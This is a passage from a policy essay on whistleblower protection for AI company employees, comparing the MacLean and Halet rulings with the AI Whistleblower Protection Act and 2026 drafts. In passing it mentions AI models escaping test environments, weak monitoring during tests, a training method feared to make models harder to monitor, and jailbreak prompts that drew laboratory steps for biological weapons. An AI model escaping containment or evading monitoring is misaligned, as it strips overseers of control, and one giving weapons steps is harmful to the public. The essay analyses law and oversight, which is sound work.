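The facts of the American case come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015). On 26 July 2003, the Department of Homeland Security issued a confidential warning that al Qaeda was planning suicide hijackings, at least one of which might come before the end of the summer. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) called in all its air marshals for briefings. An official told MacLean that the hijackers meant to smuggle weapons in camera equipment or children's toys.

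A few days later, the TSA sent the marshals a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas, MacLean's base, until early August. MacLean thought this was dangerous and illegal, because federal law required a marshal on every flight that presented a high security risk and gave priority to long non-stop flights. A supervisor told him the agency had no money left for hotels. He then called the office of the department's Inspector General, an internal watchdog, where an agent said nothing could be done.

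MacLean went to a reporter at MSNBC, which published a story saying that marshals would no longer cover cross-country or international flights because the TSA did not want to pay for hotel rooms. Several members of Congress criticised the decision. Within 24 hours, the TSA had put the marshals back on the flights.

In 2004 MacLean appeared on television in disguise to criticise the marshals' dress code, which he believed made them easy to spot, and colleagues recognised his voice. During the investigation that followed, he admitted that he was also the source of the 2003 story. The TSA fired him in April 2006 for revealing "sensitive security information", a category of unclassified material that its own rules barred employees from releasing.

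The TSA sent the message to the marshals' phones unencrypted and without that label. According to The American Conservative, the agency did not apply the label until months after it had fired MacLean. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *9th circuit rules disclosure ex air marshal sensitive security info* reports that an appeals court in San Francisco upheld the label because the rules in force in 2003 already covered details of where marshals were working. MacLean had therefore broken a secrecy rule by passing on the message, even though it was unmarked at the time.

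### Who may hear what under the US statute

MacLean relied on a statute that protects most federal employees. Under its central provision, which dates from 1978, an agency may not punish an employee for disclosing what the employee reasonably believes is evidence of a breach of a law or official rule, serious mismanagement or waste, misuse of power, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". The danger test originated in this provision. Illinois also uses it, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would apply it to AI companies.

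The danger is a separate item on the list, so it need not involve anything illegal. MacLean could be wrong about the law on air marshals and still qualify for protection if he had reasonable grounds to think the cancellations put passengers at risk. The provision also doesn't limit who may hear the disclosure, so it can protect an employee who talks to a reporter.

An employee who discloses information publicly loses protection if a law specifically prohibits the disclosure, or if an executive order (a formal directive from the President) specifically requires secrecy in the interest of national defence or foreign affairs. The executive order exception covers classified information.

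Employees who hold such information can still report it to certain officials. A separate clause in the U.S. Code's *5 USC 2302* covers the same kinds of wrongdoing and danger without either exception. It protects disclosure to an agency's Inspector General, to the Special Counsel (who heads an independent office that handles federal employees' complaints), or to someone the agency head has chosen to receive such reports. The U.S. Code (2023) repeats this division in a companion section on disclosures to the Special Counsel.

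This is a form of tiered disclosure, since the permitted audience depends on how sensitive the information is. Congress has set stricter limits where employees routinely handle secrets. The U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the Federal Bureau of Investigation* protects FBI staff only when they disclose information to specified recipients, such as their superiors or the Inspector General. Congress left the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence bodies out of the main statute.

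### Why the agency's own rule did not count

MacLean accepted before the Supreme Court that the TSA's rules had forbidden his disclosure. The dispute was over whether an agency's rule is a "law" that can remove an employee's protection. All nine justices agreed that it is not, but MacLean won by seven to two because two justices thought Congress itself had forbidden the disclosure. SCOTUSblog's *Justices adopt broad view of whistleblower protections in air marshal dispute* (2015) noted that Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion largely followed MacLean's own brief.

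Roberts noted that Congress had used the phrase "law, rule, or regulation" nine times in that section, including once in the sentence at issue, but that the exception mentions only "law". He added that the other exception requires action by the President himself, so it would be odd if any agency could create an exception of the first kind. He also pointed out that if agency rules counted, an agency could escape the statute by issuing a rule against whistleblowing. FindLaw's *MacLean v. Department of Homeland Security*, the text of the appeals court's 2013 ruling, shows that an early draft of the exception included rules and regulations, and that Congress removed them because agencies might use them to discourage employees from coming forward.

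The government also argued that the prohibition came from Congress. Under the statute it cited, the TSA "shall prescribe regulations" against disclosing information if the head of the agency decides that disclosure would harm transport security. Roberts answered that this gave the TSA the power to create a prohibition but did not create one. To show how much the statute left to the agency, he pointed to the government's own claim that it required the TSA to forbid what MacLean had done, but not to forbid an employee from saying that marshals would be absent from important flights without specifying which. The statute does not make that distinction, so it could only have come from the agency's judgement.

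The concession also suggests how MacLean might have given a safer warning. A reporter could have revealed the embarrassing fact that the TSA was saving on hotels during a hijacking alert without mentioning what kind of flight would be unprotected. The vaguer story might have caused less alarm in Congress, but it would have been less useful to a hijacker.

The ruling's argument about self-protection is its most useful part for AI companies. OpenAI's policy on raising concerns treats leaks to the media as a violation, much as the TSA's rules did. If a law protected public warnings except where the company's own policy forbade them, the company could cancel the protection by editing its policy. The Court was interpreting one statute and did not set a principle for others, but anyone drafting a law for AI companies faces the same problem, so someone other than the organisation being warned about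 must set the exception.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, agreed that an agency's rule is not enough but disagreed about the statute behind it. "Shall" generally means "must", so in her view Congress had ordered the TSA to ban harmful disclosures and left it only to work out which ones were harmful. Congress cannot name every document it wants to keep secret. She pointed to a 1978 Senate report, which gave as an example of a prohibition the statute making the Director of Central Intelligence responsible for protecting intelligence sources and methods. That statute also left most of the decisions to an agency. The example is good evidence for her reading, and Roberts did not address it.

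Sotomayor also noted that the ruling would do little to constrain Congress. If the statute had also included the words "and such disclosures are prohibited", MacLean would probably have lost. But she wrote that until Congress changed the wording, the Court had left these decisions "completely to the whims of individual employees".

### How much danger did the disclosure cause?

The government had similarly warned that protecting people like MacLean would "gravely endanger public safety", because secrecy would then depend on the individual judgement of each of the TSA's 60,000 employees, most of whom would not know all the reasons for a security decision. Achiam made nearly the same objection to the Right to Warn letter.

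In the appeals court, the government was more specific about the harm. It argued that marshals deter hijackers partly because any flight might have one on board, and that MacLean had told the world many flights would not, forcing the TSA to move scarce resources to cover the gap. The argument has some force, since anyone planning an attack could have read the story. But the gap lasted only about a day after publication, because the publicity led the TSA to close it. According to the Reporters Committee, the message had cancelled overnight missions until 9 August, so without the story those flights would have lacked marshals for longer, although would-be hijackers would have been less likely to know.

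The appeals judges thought it was reasonable to fire MacLean, leaving aside his whistleblower defence. They accepted that the threat to public safety could outweigh his belief that he was doing the right thing. The TSA had kept other marshals who had revealed sensitive information, but the judges accepted its explanation that those marshals had compromised only single flights and had shown remorse, while MacLean said he had no regrets.

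Neither the appeals court nor the Supreme Court decided whether MacLean reasonably believed that there was a substantial and specific danger. The appeals court sent that question back to the board that hears federal employees' appeals, and the Supreme Court upheld the appeals court's decision. MacLean's victory therefore meant that the TSA's rule could not deprive him of his defence, but it did not establish that he had been right to publish.

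The Supreme Court called the government's worries "legitimate" but said Congress or the President would have to deal with them. Congress could make the TSA's secrecy rules override the whistleblower statute, or exempt the agency as it had exempted the CIA. The President could issue an executive order that copied the TSA's rules. Under such an order, a marshal in MacLean's position would be protected only for telling the designated officials.

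But MacLean called the Inspector General's office before he called the reporter, and the agent told him that nothing could be done. Within a day of the story, the TSA found a way to keep marshals on the flights. A law that protects only confidential reports to officials would have kept the information from hijackers, but it would probably also have left the flights without marshals. A regulator-first design for AI therefore needs an office with the power to act, or at least somewhere else for the employee to go when the office does nothing.

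### Halet and the tax returns

Halet's case followed an earlier leak from the auditing firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which had obtained advance agreements from the Luxembourg tax authorities that let multinational companies pay very little tax. An auditor, identified in the judgment as A.D., copied 45,000 pages of confidential documents before leaving PwC in 2010 and later gave them to a journalist. A French television programme showed some of them in May 2012. Halet, who still worked at PwC, watched the programme and offered the journalist more documents.

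According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), Halet gave the journalist 14 tax returns and two covering letters. He attached them to draft emails in an account the journalist had the password to. The journalist used some of them in a second programme in 2013. In 2014, an international group of journalists put them online with A.D.'s documents, as part of the Luxleaks revelations.

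PwC dismissed Halet, and a Luxembourg court convicted him of theft from his employer and breach of professional secrecy, among other offences. The appeal court lifted his suspended prison sentence but kept the €1,000 fine. It acquitted the journalist, and the Luxembourg courts eventually acquitted A.D. of the offences connected with the tax documents. The courts refused Halet the same protection because they thought his documents had added little to what the public already knew.

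Halet complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression. A seven-judge panel ruled against him in 2021. In February 2023 the Grand Chamber, a larger panel that reconsiders important cases, ruled for him by 12 votes to 5 and awarded him €15,000 in damages and €40,000 in costs. Voorhoof (2023), in *Halet v Luxembourg*, called the judgment highly instructive and protective for whistleblowers.

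### The six criteria

The court applied six criteria from its 2008 decision in *Guja v. Moldova* and refined some of them. It did not define the term "whistleblower".

| Criterion | What the judges ask | Their answer for Halet |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Could the employee have used a more discreet route that worked? | No. Going to the media was acceptable |
| Authenticity | Did the employee check, as far as possible, that the information was accurate? | Yes. Nobody disputed that the documents were genuine |
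| Good faith | Did the employee act for personal gain or out of a grudge? | No. He wanted to inform the public |
| Public interest | How much does the public need to know this? | Enough to outweigh the harm |
| Harm | What damage did the disclosure do, and to whom? | Some damage to PwC, its clients and professional secrecy |
| Penalty | How severe was the punishment, and would it frighten others? | Too severe, though the fine was small |

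The judges consider each criterion separately, in no fixed order, and then consider them all together. An employee who checked the information carefully can still be protected if it turns out to be wrong, but someone who spreads a rumour without evidence cannot.

None of the six criteria directly covers whether the employee could have made the point with less material. Luxembourg's Attorney-General had argued that Halet handed over the documents "without reservation or restriction" and could have spoken about tax avoidance without breaking professional secrecy. The European judges considered the documents mainly under the criteria of public interest and harm. A future court could count unnecessary detail as part of the harm, but the criteria do not require an employee to remove it.

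### Conduct that is legal but "reprehensible"

The tax arrangements were lawful, but the court held that disclosing them could still be protected. It said the public interest in a disclosure is usually strongest when the information concerns unlawful acts, weaker when it concerns acts that are legal but "reprehensible", and weakest when it concerns matters that only provoke a debate about whether they harm the public. The judges added that information about lawful conduct can still be particularly important, and cited *Heinisch v. Germany*, in which an employee had revealed staff shortages at a state-owned company that cared for the elderly.

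A developer that rushes its safety tests, like a care home with too few nurses, may put people who rely on it at risk without breaking any law. On this reasoning, an employee who described the one-week test of GPT-4o would have a good argument that the information was in the public interest. The court also noted that companies "inevitably and knowingly" expose themselves to close scrutiny, so OpenAI's status as a private business would not defeat the argument.

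The legality of the conduct also affected which channel Halet could use. The court normally expects employees to go first to a superior or another competent body, unless that route is unreliable or exposes them to retaliation. But Halet had no violation to report. Helping clients reduce their tax was PwC's ordinary business, and his managers were unlikely to stop because he objected. The judges said that an employee in such a situation may go directly outside the firm, including to the media where necessary.

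Oddly, this means that an employee who discovers a crime should usually try a manager first, while one who objects to the company's lawful business may be able to go straight to a journalist. The reasoning makes sense if the only question is whether an internal report could work. It doesn't account for whether the information is dangerous, which has to be considered as part of the harm.

How far the reasoning in Halet would apply to an AI company depends on the practice being disclosed. OpenAI had promised to test its models for severe dangers, so an employee could reasonably have asked the board to insist on a longer test of GPT-4o. Astra's design is closer to Halet's situation, because the company had chosen it and its chief scientist had defended it in public. But a warning about Astra might have revealed an algorithmic secret, and the judges would have had to weigh that too.

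### Weighing the public interest against the harm

The Luxembourg judges had turned Halet down because his documents contained no "essential, new and previously unknown" information. The European judges thought this too strict. They said that public debates go on for years and that people sometimes have to raise the alarm several times before anyone acts. Halet's documents were also easier to understand than A.D.'s complicated agreements, since they were tax returns, which any taxpayer can understand, and they belonged to well-known companies. Halet's side pointed out that papers attached to one group's returns recorded annual general meetings lasting one minute on average, which suggested that the group did no real business in Luxembourg.

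The court accepted that PwC's reputation had suffered, especially among clients who had trusted it with their data, but found no evidence of lasting damage. After what the press called a difficult year, the firm's turnover and workforce had grown. PwC had asked for only one euro in compensation in the criminal case, although Halet also had to let it register a €10 million mortgage on his property.

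Earlier cases had considered only the harm a disclosure did to the employer. The judges ruled that courts must now consider all its harmful effects, including those on other people and the public. In Halet's case, the wider effects were the damage to PwC's clients, the theft of the data and the breach of professional secrecy, which exists so that clients can trust their advisers.

This change matters more for AI than the outcome of the case does. Suppose an employee publishes prompts that make a model give effective advice on biological weapons. Under the older test, a court would have weighed the public's interest in knowing about the flaw against the damage to the company, and might well have favored the employee. The test in *Halet* also requires the court to count the risk that someone uses the prompts to kill people, which had no obvious place in the older test.

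The court decided that the public interest outweighed all these harms together. It explained this in a single paragraph and did not say how much weight it gave to the theft or the breach of secrecy. It also held that the size of the fine mattered less than the conviction itself, which came on top of Halet's dismissal and could discourage others from speaking.

### The dissenting judges

Five judges dissented, but none of them rejected protection for revealing lawful conduct that is reprehensible. Four of them said in a joint opinion that Halet's disclosures fell into that category.

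They objected to the wider category of information that sparks a debate. Almost anything can spark one, they wrote, even a leader's health or a politician's bank balance, and professional secrecy protects such information for good reason. They found the category so vague that neither a potential whistleblower nor a prosecutor could know in advance what it covered. They also considered it unnecessary, since the court could have decided the case without it. The fifth judge to vote against Halet, Jon Fridrik Kjølbro, also did so because of this category.

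The four dissenters also drew a distinction that would matter to AI companies. In earlier cases the court had protected journalists and publishers who revealed confidential information, but the doctor or official who leaked it remained bound by a duty of secrecy. The dissenters feared that *Halet* would blur this distinction. They were also surprised that the majority gave so much extra weight to the harm and still found that the case for disclosure outweighed it.

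That last criticism is fair, because the court's explanation is too short to show why the balance came out as it did. The complaint about vagueness is also persuasive for the widest category. Many disputed practices at AI companies would spark a debate, even the decision to build a more capable model, and an employee who relied on this category would be taking a large risk. Someone who reveals that a company ignored a specific warning about a specific danger has a much stronger case that the disclosure falls within the category that all the judges accepted.

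### Who decides what is too sensitive, and when

Under the American statute, Congress and the President decide in advance which categories of information are too sensitive for the public, and a court only checks whether the information falls into one of them. In *Halet*, judges decided after publication, when they could read the documents and had some knowledge of the consequences.

An employee can plan better under the American approach, at least in principle. MacLean could have looked for a statute that forbade his disclosure, though he would have had to guess how the Supreme Court would read it. The appeals judges had called it "a very close case", and the Supreme Court ruled almost nine years after he lost his job. Halet had to guess how judges would weigh half a dozen considerations, and he waited about ten years after handing over the documents for a final ruling.

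The danger in the American approach is that a category may be too wide. The Trade Secrets Act, which counts as a specific prohibition, punishes federal employees who reveal companies' confidential information. According to the appeals court, the Act covers trade secrets and also a firm's "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus". Suppose a government employee who evaluates AI models learned from a developer that it had shortened a safety test to one week. The test's length might count as part of the company's operations, so the employee could lose protection for telling a newspaper, even though the fact would not help an attacker. The employee could still safely tell the Inspector General.

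A judge who weighs each case can treat that fact differently from a training method, but only after the employee has taken the risk of disclosing it. A rule made in advance is better for model weights and working weapons prompts, because a judge cannot undo their release. Case-by-case weighing is more useful for a case like Astra, because a drafter could not easily have written a category to cover it.

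### How far the rulings reach

Neither ruling would help most people at the leading AI companies. The American statute covers federal employees, so an engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic cannot rely on it. The European Convention binds only the states that are parties to it, and the United States is not a party. The United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, is a party, and the court expects national judges to follow its criteria.

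Even there, an employee would have to base the argument on the state's conduct. Halet won because Luxembourg had convicted him, and the court did not order PwC to give him his job back. The court has also said that states must sometimes protect free expression in disputes between private parties, so a British employee who lost an unfair dismissal case might be able to complain that the courts had failed to do so. That would take more steps than relying on a statute that forbids the dismissal.

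The information in both cases was also much less dangerous than the worst that an AI employee could release. Luxembourg defended Halet's conviction mainly as protecting PwC's reputation and its clients' confidentiality. A government that punished someone for publishing weapons instructions could rely on national security, public safety and the prevention of crime, which Article 10 lists as reasons to restrict speech. MacLean's disclosure did concern a physical danger, but the TSA could remove it by putting the marshals back on the planes. A company can block a published jailbreaking prompt on its own servers, but it cannot take back instructions that someone has already obtained with it.

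## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act: protection for telling the government

The statute that protected MacLean lets federal employees report a danger even when nobody has broken the law. No federal statute gives engineers at AI companies the same right. On 15 May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa and five colleagues proposed one, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (*S. 1792*, 2025). The six sponsors are evenly split between Republicans and Democrats. The bill would protect people who warn the government or their own employer, but not people who warn the public.

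### What an employee could report, and to whom

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers two kinds of information. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. An "AI security vulnerability" is any security lapse that could let someone, including a foreign entity, steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. An employee who is wrong about either is still protected if the belief was reasonable.

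The danger clause is slightly narrower than the one for federal employees, who can disclose evidence of a danger. An AI engineer would also have to believe that the company had failed to respond to the danger properly. An engineer who finds a danger and reports it to an agency the same day might not qualify for protection, because the company would not have had time to respond.

The security clause is easier to satisfy, because a lapse counts if it "could potentially" allow a theft, and the employee does not have to show that anyone has tried. But the clause covers only people acquiring the technology, not models escaping from their test environments, so the two OpenAI employees who complained about poor monitoring during tests would have needed the danger clause. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could have called their fears speculative.

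The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. It applies to almost any business that pays them, including hospitals that use AI as well as companies that build it. But it does not protect people the company does not pay. METR takes no payment for its reviews, so if its staff reported OpenAI to the government, the bill would probably not stop OpenAI from retaliating by cutting off their access.

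The bill would protect an employee who reports to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, any member of Congress or any congressional committee. It would also protect people who testify in these bodies' investigations. It does not cover testimony to a city council, so the testimony that Coxon and Kokotajlo gave in New York would not have qualified. Inside the company, the employee could tell a supervisor or anyone else working there who seems to have the authority to investigate or fix the problem. That probably includes the board, although a company might argue that an outside director does not "work for" it.

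### Contracts and remedies

No contract, company policy or condition of employment could waive or alter these rights. A company could still ask its staff to sign a broad nondisclosure agreement, but it could not use the agreement to defeat a claim under the bill. It also could not force the employee into private arbitration first. The agreement would remain valid against someone who spoke to a newspaper.

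An employee who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the department had not made a final decision after 180 days, the employee could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025), in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, show why the option to sue matters with the case of the Boeing whistleblower John Barnett. The same department already handles aviation workers' complaints, and it took nearly four years to investigate his.

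Before suing, an employee must file a complaint with the department under the rules of the aviation statute, which gives workers 90 days. The bill allows up to six years to bring a lawsuit, or three from the time the employee learns the relevant facts, but an employee who spent a year looking for a lawyer before filing that complaint would probably lose the claim.

The aviation statute's rules on proof are more helpful. The employee has to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This burden on the company matters because companies usually give another reason for the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that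 the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under the bill, OpenAI would have had to support its explanation with clear and convincing evidence once she had shown that a protected report contributed to her dismissal.

An employee who wins would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. The value of the award depends on whether "back pay" includes equity. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for an Anthropic engineer, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. Twice a year's pay would be about $1.1 million with equity included, but between $480,000 and $620,000 if only cash counts. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let an employee recover lost equity in some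 form, but they want this written into the law.

### Does the bill forbid going to the press?

Descriptions of the bill can leave its treatment of public disclosure unclear. Bullock and Arnold write that it probably won't protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. Wilson and colleagues, who support the bill, describe an ideal law that would let employees share trade secrets with oversight bodies "though public disclosure is prohibited".

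Grassley's bill does not prohibit employees from speaking to journalists, but journalists are not on its list of people an employee can safely tell. Someone who speaks to a newspaper therefore has to rely on whatever protection other laws offer, which for a private-sector employee is usually very little. Contracts and trade secret law may separately forbid the disclosure.

The bill leaves public disclosure unprotected but does not prohibit it, and the difference matters to an employee who both reports to the government and speaks publicly. Suppose an engineer reports a danger to an agency in March, hears nothing and gives an interview in June, and the company then fires the engineer. If the bill prohibited public disclosure, the company would have an obvious defence. As the bill stands, the March report remains protected despite the interview. The company would have to prove that it would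 have fired the engineer over the interview alone, and it might well succeed.

### The defence amendment and the House draft

Two proposals from June 2026 contain similar protections. One is amendment 6115, which Grassley and Senator Chris Coons of Delaware filed to the bill that authorises defence spending. Congress passes a version every year, so the bill can carry measures that would not get a vote of their own. Sayidali and colleagues describe the protections as "nearly identical" to those in S. 1792. They say the amendment adds protection for contractors, but S. 1792 already covers them.

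The House proposal differs much more. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It has the same recipients and remedies as S. 1792 but defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, with no category for weak security. To be protected, an employee who reported that model weights were on an unprotected laptop would have to find a federal rule against it.

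The draft may still protect reports of danger through a cross-reference. It also covers "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the statute for federal employees, one of which contains the danger test. If a court took this to mean that AI employees may report the same kinds of information as civil servants, an engineer would be protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. But those paragraphs were written for government employees, and a company would argue that they add no protection for anyone else. A drafter who wanted to protect reports of danger could copy the clause from S. 1792.

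The draft would also make more conduct illegal, which partly makes up for the narrow definition. Large developers would have to admit licensed outside auditors, and a developer that denied auditors necessary access could have to pay up to $1 million a day. When METR reviewed Anthropic, the company could drop a planned check without breaking any law. Under the draft, an employee who told an agency that managers were hiding records from an auditor would be reporting a breach of federal law.

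In exchange, the draft would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) lists the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois among those affected. Illinois's general whistleblower statute would probably remain in force, because the draft exempts laws that apply to every industry.

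None of the three proposals appears to have become law by December 2026:

- The Senate sent S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions in May 2025. The bill tracker PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* still places it there and records no hearings.
- The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June shows that the Senate ordered amendment 6115 "to lie on the table", which means that senators could take it up later. They filed more than 230 amendments to the defence bill that day. Another AI measure did get into the Senate's version by mid-July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), but there is no sign that Grassley's amendment joined it.
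- The House draft had no bill number in June. In August, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up an AI bill of that name in September, with new language on containing models after the attack on Hugging Face. It is unclear whether that bill grew out of the draft.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Anything it has not passed by then lapses, and sponsors would have to start again.

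### Three documents

Suppose S. 1792 were in force and an employee of an AI company had three documents. The first is a short note recording that managers skipped a test for biological risk before they released a model. No law required the test. The second is a report on an earlier test, which includes the prompts that got the model to give laboratory steps, and the steps themselves. The third is a file describing an unpublished training method.

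| Document | To an agency | To a member of Congress | To a newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note about the skipped test | Protected, if the employee reasonably believes the company neglected a specific danger | The same | Unprotected. The company could fire the employee and sue for breach of contract |
| Test report with hazardous steps | Probably protected, though trade secret law leaves some doubt | The same, with a greater risk that the steps spread | Unprotected, and readers could misuse the steps |
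| File on the training method | Protected only if the method bears on a danger or a security lapse, with the same doubt | The same | Unprotected, with probable liability for revealing a trade secret |

Publishing the note would do no harm, but the note might be too weak to earn protection anywhere. The company could say that a missing test proves only that nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The employee needs a reason to think the danger was specific, and the test report provides one because it shows that an earlier test had already got the model to produce working steps.

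The employee can report that finding without revealing the steps. Wilson and colleagues point out that a company's safety process might count as a trade secret while its result, such as a finding of substantial risk, might not. One sentence about the result could therefore make the note much stronger with little added risk. An official who doubted the sentence could ask for the full report.

An employee who hands over the full report may not be protected, because the bill covers only a "lawful act" of providing information and gives no immunity from trade secret law. The existing federal immunity covers confidential reports about a suspected violation of law, and skipping the test broke no law. The company could therefore argue that the employee disclosed a trade secret unlawfully and so has no protection under the bill either. The employee would answer that Congress can't have meant to protect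 reports of dangers that break no law but not the evidence for them. A court might well agree, but by then the employee would already have lost the job.

The bill treats disclosures to an agency and to a member of Congress alike, but the risks of sending them laboratory steps differ. Federal law punishes agency staff who reveal companies' confidential information. Members of Congress have constitutional protection for what they say in debate, so a member could read a document aloud there without legal consequences. Few of the 535 voting members employ anyone who could judge which lines of a biology report are dangerous. A careful employee would send Congress the note and the finding, and offer the steps only to an agency with experts and secure storage, but the bill would equally protect one who emailed the whole report to every congressional office.

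The training file is the hardest to justify sending to anyone. If the method makes the model harder to monitor, as critics feared with Astra, an agency may need the file to judge the danger. If the problem is that the file sits on a server anyone can open, the employee can report the server without sending the file. If the method is unrelated to any danger, the bill doesn't protect sharing it, even with the government.

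### The case for telling officials first

Shortly before Grassley introduced the bill, LawAI argued that lawmakers could let employees report dangers without exposing company secrets by controlling who receives the reports. An official can read about a training method and act on the information without a competitor seeing it. LawAI suggested that if companies feared for their secrets, the law could protect only reports to a designated government office that handles such material securely.

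This answers much of Achiam's objection to letting safety staff release information on their own judgement. Under S. 1792, an employee decides only whether to show information to an official, and someone else decides later whether to make it public. An employee's mistake therefore wastes the official's time rather than causing a publication that may be impossible to undo.

Other industries already work in a similar way. Wilson and colleagues cite the federal rule on highly hazardous chemicals, which requires employers to give trade secret information to the people who investigate accidents and audit safety. Employers may ask these people to sign confidentiality agreements but can't withhold the information.

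The bill also reduces the tension between disclosure and security, because it protects employees who report weak security. A company that neglects its defences has a reason to keep quiet about it, and so do the managers responsible. Under the bill, an engineer whose warnings they ignored could go to a law enforcement agency, which might already know who was trying to break in. If the bill had been law when OpenAI suffered an intrusion in 2023, an employee who disagreed with the decision not to tell the FBI could have reported it to the bureau with legal protection.

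Protecting disclosures about dangers as well as crimes makes sense because the law is slow to catch up with AI. Bullock and Arnold compare AI with Napster, the music-sharing service founded in 1999. By the time courts had settled whether Napster was legal, successors with slightly different technology had appeared, and the Supreme Court did not rule against those until 2005. In the meantime, an employee who had to name a violation could only have guessed whether the service was breaking the law.

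The bill would place little burden on companies. It only requires them to refrain from punishing people who report lawfully, not to run tests, file reports or delay products. Bullock and Arnold think the government would gain a lot, and note that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Ganz and Koch cite research in which whistleblowers uncovered 40 percent of fraud, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits.

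These figures probably make the bill look more effective than it would be. The commission pays rewards, about $5 million per person on average, while S. 1792 offers only compensation to those who suffer retaliation. The commission also deals with fraud, which is illegal and which investigators know how to recognize. An agency that receives a report about a lawful but possibly dangerous training run has to decide first whether there is a danger, and then whether it has the power to act.

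### What can happen to a report

LawAI wanted any federal law to set up a hotline or an office for AI reports, preferably at an agency used to handling sensitive information about AI. S. 1792 sets up neither. It refers to "the appropriate regulatory official", but the United States has no general AI regulator, so employees would have to work out who that official is.

Employees might report to the wrong agency. The government's best-known experts on advanced models work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of a standards institute that does not regulate anyone. A company could therefore argue that the center is not a "regulatory agency" and that a report sent there has no protection. A report to a law enforcement agency would be more clearly protected, but the officer who received it might not be able to tell a serious test failure from a trivial one. The House draft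 would partly solve this problem by giving the center's director the power to make rules and license auditors.

An agency can also do nothing, like the watchdog that MacLean called. The bill does not require an agency to investigate or to reply by any deadline. Ganz and Koch write that potential whistleblowers stay silent mainly because they expect nobody to act. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee thought that for urgent concerns "anonymous disclosure to journalists might be the most effective approach", but would have preferred a more structured channel if one existed. Another had never heard of any government channel.

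Sensitive material may still leak after an employee reports it to the government. Each report puts a copy on another computer, and an agency that collected accounts of every AI company's weaknesses would attract spies, as METR attracted hackers. The bill doesn't specify how recipients should store what they receive. It also doesn't guarantee the employee's anonymity, and in a team of five people, a company may be able to guess who sent a report from its subject alone.

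Officials may also prefer not to embarrass a company, because the government buys AI and wants American developers to stay ahead of China's. They may regard a safety complaint as a nuisance. The evidence is mixed. In June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department only partially restored Anthropic's Mythos 5 after two weeks of negotiation over the model's safeguards, so it was not lenient with the company. But the negotiation was between the company and the government, and an employee with contrary evidence would have had no part in it.

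The bill's best remedy for a captured or idle agency is to let employees go to Congress. An employee may approach any member, including an opponent of the administration, and that member can hold a press conference. The public can then learn of a danger without the employee choosing what to publish. Members do take up such causes, as when twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about its dismissed researchers, but members of the minority party usually cannot force a company to reply.

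If no member of Congress takes an interest, the public may never learn of the concern. The employee keeps the job and the company's information stays secret, but the public can't tell whether officials investigated and found no danger, which would be an acceptable result, or never read the report, which would be a poor one.

### What the AI Whistleblower Initiative wants to change

Ganz and Koch's guide sets out what a stronger law would contain. Many of its proposals address the particular ways AI companies can put pressure on their staff, including through equity and visas. Many engineers are not US citizens and may have to leave the country if they lose their jobs, which makes it hard to pursue a case. Ganz and Koch would let them stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct they reported occurred.

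The guide also recommends explicit protection for "duty speech", the warnings people give as part of their normal work. A researcher whose job is to test models records dangerous results every week. If the company fires the researcher for reporting one, it can argue that the report was a work assignment, not whistleblowing. S. 1792 does not address this argument, which safety staff are the most likely to face. The guide would also extend protection to outside evaluators, board members and job applicants.

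To deter retaliation, some proposals would treat a dismissal within 90 days of a report as unlawful unless the company could show otherwise. Fines would rise with the company's revenue, and individual managers could face criminal penalties. The 90-day rule would help honest employees whose managers invent a pretext for firing them, but it would also give employees who expect to be fired for poor work a reason to file a report first. Requiring employees to reasonably believe what they report would prevent the most obvious abuses.

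For hazardous information, the most useful changes concern the agencies that receive reports. Ganz and Koch would require these agencies to have technical experts available, keep reports and identities confidential, accept anonymous reports, and acknowledge and answer reports within a fixed time. The agencies would also publish anonymised figures on how many reports they received and what resulted, so that outsiders could see, without learning any company's secrets, whether an agency was ignoring reports.

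The guide proposes extending immunity from civil and criminal liability to every protected disclosure, which would settle the doubt about the employee's test report. Wilson and colleagues suggest a narrower change, extending the trade secret immunity to reports of significant risks to public welfare. They would also protect employees who report that a company has broken its public safety commitments. This protection would have helped the people who knew about the one-week test of GPT-4o, since OpenAI had made such a commitment to the White House.

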